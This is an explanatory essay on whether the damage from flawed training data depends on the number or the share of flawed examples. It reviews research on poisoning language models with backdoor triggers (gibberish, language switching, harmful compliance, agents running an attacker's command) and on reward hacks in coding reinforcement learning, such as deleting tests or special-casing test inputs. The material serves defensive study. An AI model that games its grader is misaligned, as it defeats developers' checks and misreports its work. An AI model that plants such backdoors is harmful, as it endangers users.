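# Absolute number versus proportion of flawed training examples: data poisoning and exploitable reinforcement learning environments

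## Number, share and dilution

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the material someone else uses to train a machine learning model. Training material also contains flaws that nobody planted, and these can teach a model unwanted behaviour too. In both cases, the developer would like to know whether the damage depends on the number of flawed examples or on their proportion of the whole. If it depends on the proportion, adding good examples is an easy remedy.

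Suppose a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt 1,000 tasks and reinforcing the attempts that score well. In 50 of the tasks, the scoring program is faulty and gives full marks to some attempts that do not do the task. Nobody has found these faulty tasks. Would adding 9,000 sound tasks help?

A flawed example is any training item that teaches or rewards something the developer does not want. The count is the absolute number of flawed examples. The share, which papers also call the rate, fraction or proportion, is the count divided by the total number of examples. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, the count is 50 and the share is 5%. Dilution is the addition of clean examples while the count stays fixed. Adding 9,000 clean tasks, for example, lowers the share to 0.5%. An exposure is one use of a flawed example in training, so a flawed task used once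 in each of four passes through the data gives four exposures.

### Training on text

Most of what researchers know about dilution comes from models that learn by imitating text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) divides language model training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous, mostly unchecked body of web text. For example, it learns that "Paris" is likely to follow "The capital of France is". Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a question about income tax paired with a good answer.

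A poisoned example is a flawed example that somebody deliberately planted in either sort of text. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the model continues in English, so ordinary testing can easily miss such a backdoor.

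A backdoor attack is usually measured by its attack success rate, the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If a trigger phrase is meant to make the model answer in German, and 240 of 300 prompts containing the phrase get a German answer, the attack success rate is 80%. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate more generally as the average of a success score between 0 and 1, so that it also covers behaviours that vary in degree, such as toxicity.

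### Training on scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating text, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another language model that checks the work against a list of criteria. An environment is a task together with its grader, such as a code repository with a bug, an instruction to fix it, and a test suite that checks whether the fix works. A rollout is one sampled attempt, which might consist of reading the code, editing two files and submitting the fix.

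The number of exploitable environments depends on how "environment" is defined. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that some people use the word for a single container with one task and others for a collection with many. A simulated spreadsheet program, for example, may support hundreds of tasks. If those tasks share a faulty grader, the program counts as one exploitable environment under the broader definition and as hundreds under the narrower one.

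Many developers train on scores with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each task, GRPO samples a group of rollouts and compares them with each other. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Suppose eight rollouts attempt the bug and two pass the tests, earning 1 each while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two that passed get an advantage of about +1.73, so training makes them more likely, while the six that failed get about −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task that time.

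This calculation does not depend on how a rollout earned its reward. A reward hack is a rollout that earns reward through a flaw in the grader instead of by doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known hacks in coding tasks, including deleting the tests, exiting early with a success status, and special-casing the test inputs. An example of special-casing is a sorting function that cannot sort but returns the right answer for the three lists in the test. An environment is exploitable if its grader gives high reward to some reward hacks, and clean if the exploit under study earns nothing in it.

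Fifty undiscovered exploitable environments among 1,000 is plausible. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) counts a task as hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution. With single-attempt attacks, the audit found 23 hackable tasks among 100 sampled from one public set of coding tasks, SWE-bench Pro V2, and 9 among 112 in another, DeepSWE. Inspecting environments before training can also miss flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning whose developers audited its environments before launch and kept auditing during the run, when they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Some of the fixes repaired tasks that were merely broken, but others closed leaks, including one in a public set of coding tasks where the repository's version history exposed the correct fix.

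### Two ways of adding clean data

"Adding 9,000 clean environments" can mean two different things, and they lead to different numbers of exposures.

If the developer keeps the number of passes fixed, adding clean environments makes the run longer but doesn't reduce the number of visits to bad ones. With four passes through every environment, the original set takes 4,000 task visits and the enlarged set takes 40,000. Each run visits the 50 bad environments four times each, for a total of 200 exposures.

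The developer may instead keep the length of the run fixed at 4,000 task visits. With 1,000 environments, each again gets four visits, so the 50 bad ones get 200 exposures in total. With 10,000 environments, each gets only 0.4 visits on average, and the 50 bad ones get about 20 exposures in total. If that run never repeats an environment, about 30 of the 50 are never used.

| Training set | Task visits | Count | Share | Exposures |
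|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 environments, four passes | 4,000 | 50 | 5% | 200 |
| 10,000 environments, four passes | 40,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10,000 environments, fixed run | 4,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 20 |

The number of exposures to flawed examples equals the count of flawed examples times the number of passes through the set. Since the number of passes is the number of task visits divided by the size of the set, exposures also equal task visits times the flawed share. As the set grows, exposures depend only on the count if the number of passes is fixed, and only on the share if the number of visits is fixed. In the second case, only the share matters even if the model responds only to the number of bad visits.

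Which meaning applies depends largely on money, because a developer who can afford new tasks may not be able to afford a longer training run. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses around $2,400 of compute per task. At those prices, 9,000 new tasks would cost between $1.8 million and $18 million to buy. Training on them would cost a further $21.6 million if the run grew in proportion to the task set.

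Four passes is somewhat more than usual. According to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025), reinforcement learning typically shows the model each prompt only once or twice, which would reduce the 200 exposures to 50 or 100. But a developer short of tasks has good reason to repeat them. Tan and colleagues varied how often each mathematics problem was used while keeping the total number of visits fixed. They found no significant loss of performance up to 25 uses per problem, but at 100 the model overfitted. Their problems had no planted flaws, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about reward hacks. It does mean that a developer can reuse a small set many times without seeing a drop in measured performance, while the model encounters each exploitable environment in it 25 times instead of once.

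The poisoning studies mostly test dilution in the first sense, where added clean examples lengthen the run. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, they used each example once, so the number of poisoned examples equalled the number of exposures to them. In one set of pretraining experiments, they instead fixed the length of the run and varied the poisoning rate. A lower rate then also meant that the model saw fewer poisoned examples, so they plotted attack success against the number seen so far. Their results therefore bear on a developer who lengthens the run. For a developer with a fixed budget, the results support lowering the share of poisoned examples only to the extent that this reduces exposures.

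No experiment so far has varied the number and share of flawed environments separately in reinforcement learning. The data poisoning results are the nearest evidence, but environments differ from documents in at least one important way. A model learns a reward hack from an environment only if some rollout happens to find one.

### The older assumption of a fixed percentage

Until recently, researchers nearly always described a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it poisoned. In a review of 65 papers on poisoning language models, Fendley and colleagues define the poison rate as the number of poisoned training items divided by the total number, and they measure an attack's efficiency against that rate. The statistician Peter Huber had already used a share in 1964, when he described contaminated data as a mixture in which a fraction ε of the samples comes from an arbitrary other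 source. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still presents the problem in that form.

For many statistical purposes, the fraction of flawed data is the right measure. If 5% of the entries in a table of heights are 10 centimetres too high, the average is half a centimetre too high, whether the table has a thousand rows or a million. Adding clean data reduces this error, but adding data with the same contamination does not. Treating a language model as an average over its training text works poorly for backdoors, because a backdoor concerns inputs that hardly ever occur in the clean data. That data therefore contains little to offset the poisoned examples.

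There was also a practical reason to use percentages, since an attacker who controls some web pages controls a share of any dataset that developers collect from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They noted that earlier attacks had worked at rates as low as 0.001%.

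An experiment that varies the percentage of poisoned data in a dataset of fixed size cannot show whether the percentage or the absolute number matters, because the two change together. Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, and trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. Each model therefore saw up to 100 million poisoned tokens. When the researchers reduced the share to 0.001%, the number of poisoned tokens also fell a hundredfold.

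The assumption matters more as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues followed a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 12 million tokens, or about 7,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of a poisoned document in their study. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the same percentage is about 155,000 documents. Current developers train on far more tokens than the rule suggests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a model with 12 billion parameters that was pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be 10.6 billion tokens, or more than six million documents.

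If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are safer than small ones because they train on more data, so the attacker needs more poisoned documents. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, objects that this assumption implies volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist. In those experiments, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They conclude that large models are the easier target, because a larger dataset has more places to plant a document, while the number of documents needed hardly grows.

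Audits of reinforcement learning environments use the older measure, the proportion of flawed examples. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* holds that the one number a developer needs before training is the fraction of tasks that reward a wrong solution. That fraction is the right number if the harm from flawed tasks depends more on their proportion than on their absolute number.

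### What each rule predicts

A pure count rule holds that the effect depends only on how many times training uses a flawed example, regardless of the clean data used in between. If the number of passes is fixed, the developer who adds 9,000 clean environments does not reduce reward hacking, because the model still has 200 exposures to flawed environments. The effect need not be proportional to the count. There may well be a threshold, so that 20 exposures have no effect and 200 have the full effect.

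Under a pure share rule, the effect depends only on the proportion of bad environments. Fifty among 10,000 are as harmful as five among 1,000, regardless of how long training lasts, and developers can make the harm as small as they like by adding clean tasks.

The two rules make different predictions when the number of passes is fixed. When the length of the run is fixed, both predict an improvement, because dilution cuts the share of flawed examples from 5% to 0.5% and the number of exposures to them from 200 to 20. A developer who diluted the data in a run of fixed length and saw fewer reward hacks could not tell from that alone which rule applied.

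The share rule and the count rule also make different predictions when the added environments are flawed too. If the 9,000 new environments come from the same suppliers as the old ones and are just as unreliable, the enlarged set has 500 exploitable environments and the share is still 5%. The share rule then predicts no change, while the count rule predicts a worse result, because four passes now produce 2,000 exposures instead of 200.

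Real results can fall between the two rules, with clean data weakening the effect by much less than it reduces the share. They can also fall outside that range. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning runs in which adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the backdoor stronger.

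## Pretraining: 250 poisoned documents in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch to test whether a larger training set protects a model against a fixed number of poisoned documents. At 20 tokens per parameter, the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and on twice as many tokens.

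This gave eight combinations of model size and dataset size. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each setup with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance, for a total of 72 models.

### Measuring the backdoor

The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless whenever it reads a web page containing the phrase. Anthropic says it chose this behaviour because researchers can check for gibberish at any point during pretraining. They can reliably measure many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only after fine-tuning.

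Souly and colleagues detected gibberish by its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. It depends on the probability that a language model gives to each token. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose, which is fairly predictable, and high for a random string of tokens.

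The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and recorded how much the trigger raised the average perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50, which meant noticeably degraded text, as a successful attack.

### The same number worked at every size

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

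The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The table compares some of the runs. Its shares for 100 documents assume the same average document length.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Rise in perplexity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | No successful attack |
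| 600 million | 12 billion | 100 | 0.0014% | No successful attack |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 250 | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100 | 0.00006% | No successful attack |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | About 400 to 500 |

The proportion of poisoned documents alone cannot explain these results. The small model trained on 100 poisoned documents among 6 billion tokens had about 17 times the proportion of poison that the large model with 250 had, but the attack failed on the small model and worked on the large one. Among the models trained on 250 poisoned documents and the usual amount of text, the smallest had the highest proportion of poison and showed the weakest effect.

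The timing of the backdoor's appearance during training suggests a threshold in the number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity after the trigger stayed almost normal at all four sizes until 20% to 25% of the way through training, then rose steeply. By that point each model had seen 100 to 125 poisoned documents. With 250, the rise came later in training and its timing varied more. It began at about 45% of the way through training for the 2-billion-parameter model (roughly 110 poisoned documents), 55% to 60% for the two largest (roughly 145) and 75% for the smallest (roughly 190).

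The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just before the point where the attack's success rose sharply in the other runs. This would explain why 100 documents had no lasting effect, rather than two fifths of the effect of 250. The number of documents needed is better described as "near-constant" than "constant", since the smallest model apparently needed somewhat more than the others.

### Separating clean data from model size

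The larger models had more parameters and were also trained on more clean text, and the effects of these two differences might have cancelled out. The extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor, while the larger models learned more from each poisoned document. If so, a developer who kept the same model and added clean data would still benefit from dilution.

The runs with half and double the data test this possibility by changing the amount of clean text but not the model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it appeared after roughly 100 to 200, whether the model trained on 20, 40 or 80 billion tokens. Within each size, a fourfold change in clean text made no clear difference to the number of poisoned documents needed.

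The range of clean text per poisoned document is wider still when runs with 250 and 500 poisoned documents are compared. After training on the same number of poisoned documents, a run with 250 in total has used twice as much clean text as a run with 500. For the smallest model, the range was about 12 million to about 96 million tokens of clean text per poisoned document, but the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents.

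The extra runs also allow a comparison of two model sizes on nearly the same amount of text. The smaller model's longest run used 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model's shortest run used 20 billion. The larger model seems to have acquired the backdoor slightly earlier, but with three seeds per setting, the difference could be due to chance.

Nobody varied the amount of clean text separately for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Faster learning might therefore compensate for dilution in the from-scratch runs at those two sizes, although this is less likely because the smallest model showed no visible dilution across an eightfold range of clean text.

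### Spreading the poison differently

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, an open-source family of language models. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages of training. The researchers could test many arrangements of poisoned data by resuming from a checkpoint instead of doing a full pretraining run each time.

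The planted behaviour here was the switch from English to German. Unlike producing gibberish, switching languages requires the model to keep writing coherently, so this behaviour tests whether the first result holds only for attacks that make the output incoherent.

Most of these runs resumed halfway through Pythia's training, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its parameters (here, 1,024 sequences of text). The researchers varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches appeared (at every step, every second step or every fifth).

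The reported shares of poisoned data range from 0.1% to 5%. Runs with different shares had similar attack success rates once they had processed the same number of poisoned sequences. A run at 0.1% needs 50 times as much data as a run at 5% to reach that number. This range is much wider than in the runs with half and double the data, and the model size again did not change.

Some of the published details are inconsistent. The listed densities and frequencies would give overall shares between 2% and 50%, and the paper gives the length of the runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. These discrepancies make the exact range of the test uncertain, but they do not affect the main observation that attack success tracked the number of poisoned sequences despite large differences in the amount of clean data between them.

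### Why crowded batches needed more poison

The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on how many poisoned sequences the model needed to learn the backdoor. But when poisoned sequences made up more of each poisoned batch, the model had to train on more of them in total for the backdoor to work equally well.

Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the parameters, based on all the examples in a batch. Fifty poisoned sequences in the same batch contribute to only one update, whereas 50 in separate batches contribute to 50 updates, each of which can build on the one before. Examples that teach the same thing are probably also somewhat redundant within one update.

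The timing of the backdoor fits this hypothesis. When each batch contained more poisoned sequences, the model needed only slightly fewer steps to learn the backdoor, so the total number of poisoned sequences it needed went up. But the researchers did not test the hypothesis separately and leave it for further investigation. They saw the effect only when each batch contained many poisoned sequences, which they do not expect in a realistic attack.

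The from-scratch runs had a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens, so two would rarely have shared a batch. The number of poisoned documents therefore nearly equaled the number of updates that included one, and these runs cannot show which of the two matters. If the number of updates matters, adding clean data to a densely poisoned dataset could help the attack by spreading the same poisoned examples over more batches.

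Another experiment shows a limit to the hypothesis. The researchers took Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to ten batches containing only poisoned sequences. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. Those four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment, but produce only four updates, so the required number of updates is not fixed either. A completely poisoned batch evidently has a much larger effect per update than a single poisoned document, though a smaller one per example.

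That experiment mainly tested whether earlier clean training makes a model resistant to poisoning. The first checkpoint had been trained on about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the last on about 298 billion. Pythia's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, normally falls during training, so the researchers gave all three checkpoints the same rate to make them comparable. The fourfold difference in earlier clean text did not change how many poisoned batches the model needed. The number was also roughly the same when each checkpoint kept its original learning rate, though the earliest checkpoint's results were noisier.

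Souly and colleagues then had a program search for a simple equation that fitted the Pythia results. It found

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β),

where β stands for the amount of poisoned data. The size of the dataset does not appear in the equation. The values make sense if β counts completely poisoned batches: the formula then gives about 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. The researchers caution that many equations can fit such data and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The equation is a compact description of the experiment and gives no independent reason to expect the pattern to continue.

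### Why clean data might not interfere

One explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, so they need no more poisoned documents than smaller models even though they train on more clean text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, provide some evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. They planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters all trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, so the number and proportion of poisoned examples were the same for each size. For the more effective of two triggers, the average success rate was 13% for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

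These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, and they were measured after a complete course of clean post-training. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models retain the backdoor better through that training, which is different from learning it from fewer examples. Either way, a difference between large and small models cannot explain why one model needed the same amount of poison with very different amounts of clean data.

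A better explanation for that result is that training on clean data does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger. Suppose a model has begun to associate a rare phrase with gibberish. An article about tax law does not contain the phrase, so the association doesn't affect how well the model predicts the article, and training on the article leaves the association mostly intact. The association therefore strengthens with each poisoned document and weakens little in between.

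This explanation implies that rare triggers should work better than common ones. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) tested this prediction with models that write short descriptions of computer code. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, it reports higher attack success rates for triggers made from rare words or symbols absent from the clean data. The proposed reason is that a common word already has many other associations in the clean examples. The experiment supports the role of rarity, but it did not test whether a rare trigger makes the amount of clean data irrelevant.

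A trigger's success depends on more than its rarity. In the agent experiments, ordinary-looking text was a more effective trigger than a rare string of symbols. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the text succeeded on 93% of prompts and the symbols on about 11%. The two triggers also appeared in different kinds of request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how common they were.

By contrast, dilution does reduce memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with individual texts appearing up to 256 times. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorised a text less well when the training set was larger, even though the text appeared the same number of times. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend adding more data to dilute sensitive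 information.

Competition from clean text could explain the difference. A biography begins much like thousands of others, which train the model to continue with other names and dates, while a rare trigger has no such competition. The difference could also come from what the model has to learn, since memorising a biography requires storing particular details, whereas the 250 poisoned documents all teach one simple response. Neither experiment can separate these two explanations.

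Some evidence also comes from a model's internal signals. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had deliberately planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger is three Latin words that make the model switch from English to French. The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, then restored the model's original internal signals piece by piece to see which ones made it switch to French again.

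Kulumba and colleagues found that the early layers combine the trigger words into a signal at the last position of the input. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. To examine the signal along this path, they trained simple classifiers to tell French from English by the model's internal activity. In many of the middle and later layers, these classifiers labelled the triggered text as English, yet disrupting the signal in any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

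The researchers conclude that the signal travels separately from the model's ordinary language processing. If it does, training on ordinary text might have little effect on it. But the evidence for complete separation is limited. They tried to confirm it geometrically, but the ordinary distinction between French and English was poorly defined in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The final layer also handles the trigger's signal and natural French alike. The researchers examined a finished model, so they did not observe whether more clean training would have affected the signal.

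None of these experiments added clean documents in which normal text follows the trigger, which would be the most direct test. If a lack of contrary examples protects the backdoor, such documents should weaken it far more than the same number of unrelated ones.

### A mathematical model of backdoors

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, approach the question with a model that sorts points into two classes and is simple enough to solve exactly. An attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts them all in the same direction by a distance α, and gives them the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. Seddik and Seddik then calculate how strong the trigger must be for the attack to reach a given success rate.

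In the simplest version, the classifier's boundary must be straight. The poisoned points tilt the boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts a new point by α, so the total push towards the wrong class is proportional to πα². If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many points, α must be ten times as large to keep πα² the same.

The second version adds a component that learns to detect the trigger and responds to the square of the distance. The detector's strength grows with πα², and its response to a triggered point grows with another α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger therefore needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong. Both versions remain almost as accurate on clean points. In experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, the required trigger strength closely followed these two patterns.

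Seddik and Seddik present this as a theoretical counterpart to the finding of a near-constant number of poisoned documents. It shows how a model that learns its own features can be vulnerable to a very small share of poison, but it does not predict a constant count. The calculation uses the fraction of poisoned data, not the number of poisoned documents, and if the trigger stays the same, πα⁴ falls as clean data is added. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in every run, but keeping πα⁴ constant over the 22-fold increase in data between their smallest and largest models would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong.

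In the small models, 100 poisoned documents failed even though their share of the training data was much higher than that of the 250 documents that worked in the largest model. A text trigger so strong that even the smallest share was more than enough therefore would not reconcile the theory with these results. The theory would need a further assumption, for example that a larger model detects the same phrase more strongly. It also describes a classifier with unlimited data at a fixed mixture, not a language model that encounters poisoned documents one after another.

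### Larger models and harder behaviours

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters, and the models in these experiments were trained on at most about 43 tokens per parameter. In a training set as large as Mellum2's 10.6 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents of the same length would make up about 0.000004% of the text, a fortieth of the smallest share at which the attack worked. The results suggest that the smaller share alone would not prevent a backdoor, but the experiments did not include a training set that large.

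*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French language models that includes the one Kulumba and colleagues examined. The developers planted triggers that make the models switch to French or German, and each poisoned text appeared once in training. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switched language on about 99% of test documents, although the triggers made up only 0.00005% of its training tokens. A tiny share can therefore be enough in a model of that size, but the reported results do not show how success changes with the number of poisoned texts, so it is unclear whether 250 would have been enough.

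A more serious limitation is that both behaviours, producing gibberish and changing language, are simple responses that hardly depend on what the user asked. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, but they leave open whether planting more complex behaviours in pretraining would need more data.

Hu and colleagues later found that 250 poisoned documents were not enough for their agent backdoor. In one set of runs, they gave each model about 25 tokens per parameter, much as in the original experiments, and varied the number of poisoned documents. After post-training, 250 documents produced no successful attacks at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500, the success rate was at most 0.1% in the two smaller models. With 50,000 and the rare trigger, the rate was 0.6% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter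 model.

With the same trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000, and 20% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned (about 500,000 documents). Each figure comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated the last setting with other seeds, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The smaller differences therefore mean little, and the data are too noisy to show whether a constant number of poisoned documents would work at every model size.

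They do show that 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor that survives to the finished product. It is less clear why, because Hu and colleagues changed two things at once compared with the earlier work. They tried to plant a more complicated behaviour, and they measured it after post-training instead of during pretraining. The 250 documents may have been too few to teach the behaviour, or the models may have learned it and then lost it. Measurements taken before post-training do not show which happened, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test prompts.

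## Fine-tuning: a fixed set of poisoned examples among more and more clean ones

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data much more widely while keeping the same model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter assistant model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Because they used the same model in every run, faster learning by larger models could not mask an effect of dilution.

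### A hundredfold increase in clean data

The fine-tuning data taught the model to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with a trigger phrase, in which case the planted behaviour was to comply. Each dataset contained three kinds of examples: poisoned examples, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmless instructions with their answers. The researchers shuffled the examples (putting the poisoned ones all first or all last changes the results) and used each one once, in batches of 32. They repeated each setting five times and reported the median.

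Attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples and changed little with a hundred times as much data. The models still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing, and they mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger.

Only the number of harmless instructions grew in these runs. The researchers always included as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a dataset of 100,000 with 50 poisoned examples had 50 refusals and 99,900 harmless instructions. The refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poisoned ones, since they show the same kind of request without the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor survives a large amount of unrelated data, but it didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

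The runs also bear on the idea that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data. A dataset of 1,000 examples makes only about 31 batches, and 50 poisoned examples would land in about 25 of them. In a dataset of 100,000, nearly all 50 would land in separate batches. The model therefore gets about twice as many updates that include poison with the larger dataset, but the attack was not visibly more successful. Either the number of updates matters less than the number of examples, or the extra clean data offset the effect of the extra poisoned updates.

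Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's fine-tuning service. They found the same pattern, although GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI does not publish how the service trains the model, so the reason is unknown.

They also taught GPT-3.5 to answer in German after a trigger. The clean data consisted of English questions and answers, and the batch size was 1, so each poisoned example had its own training update. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

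Within the reported range, the smallest dataset could need 50 poisoned examples and the largest 90. Even then, the requirement would have less than doubled while the dataset grew a hundredfold. A rise of that size would be hard to detect, because the largest runs were expensive and the researchers did few of them. At 100,000 examples, they ran two trials each with 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples and one at every other count.

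### A formula for the effect of clean data

As with the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues had a program search for a simple equation that fitted the results. For Llama it found

attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. On average, the equation misses the measured rate by 0.7 percentage points.

Each additional poisoned example makes 0.86^β 14% smaller. With many poisoned examples it is close to zero, and any n raised to a power close to zero is close to 1. The success rate then approaches its ceiling of 86% regardless of the size of the dataset. With few poisoned examples, the exponent is large enough for n to matter. The formula gives these values:

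| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

According to the formula, dilution helps against a very small number of poisoned examples. It cuts the attack's success rate by almost two thirds when there are 10 poisoned examples, but by only 12 percentage points when there are 20, and it has practically no effect when there are 50.

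Rearranging the formula gives the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs for a chosen success rate s. Dividing by 0.86 and taking logarithms gives

ln(0.86 / s) = 0.86^β · ln n.

Taking logarithms again and solving for β gives

β = (ln ln n − ln ln(0.86 / s)) / 0.151,

where 0.151 is −ln 0.86. The size of the dataset appears only as ln ln n, the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples it rises from 1.93 to 2.44. Dividing the difference by 0.151 gives 3.4, so the attacker needs three or four more poisoned examples, whatever the target. For a success rate of 80%, the requirement rises from about 30 to about 34, while the required share falls from 3% to 0.034%.

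The formula gives absurd results far outside the tested range. It implies that a developer would need a dataset of about 10^567 examples to halve the success of 50 poisoned ones.

For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, the program found

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

which also makes the requirement grow with ln ln n. As printed, this equation puts the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Rounding may explain the mismatch. If the 0.9 stands for 0.94, for example, the equation gives 54 and 63.

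Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would again fit about as well, and that the choice depends on which mathematical operations the program may use. Their rule was also to select the simplest equation that included the dataset size, which partly explains why it appears in these two formulas. The Pythia equation leaves it out, an exception that is not explained. The runs support a weak effect of clean data, but they do not establish that the number of poisoned examples needed follows ln ln n rather than some other slowly growing function, or that it grows at all.

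### Learning rate and model size

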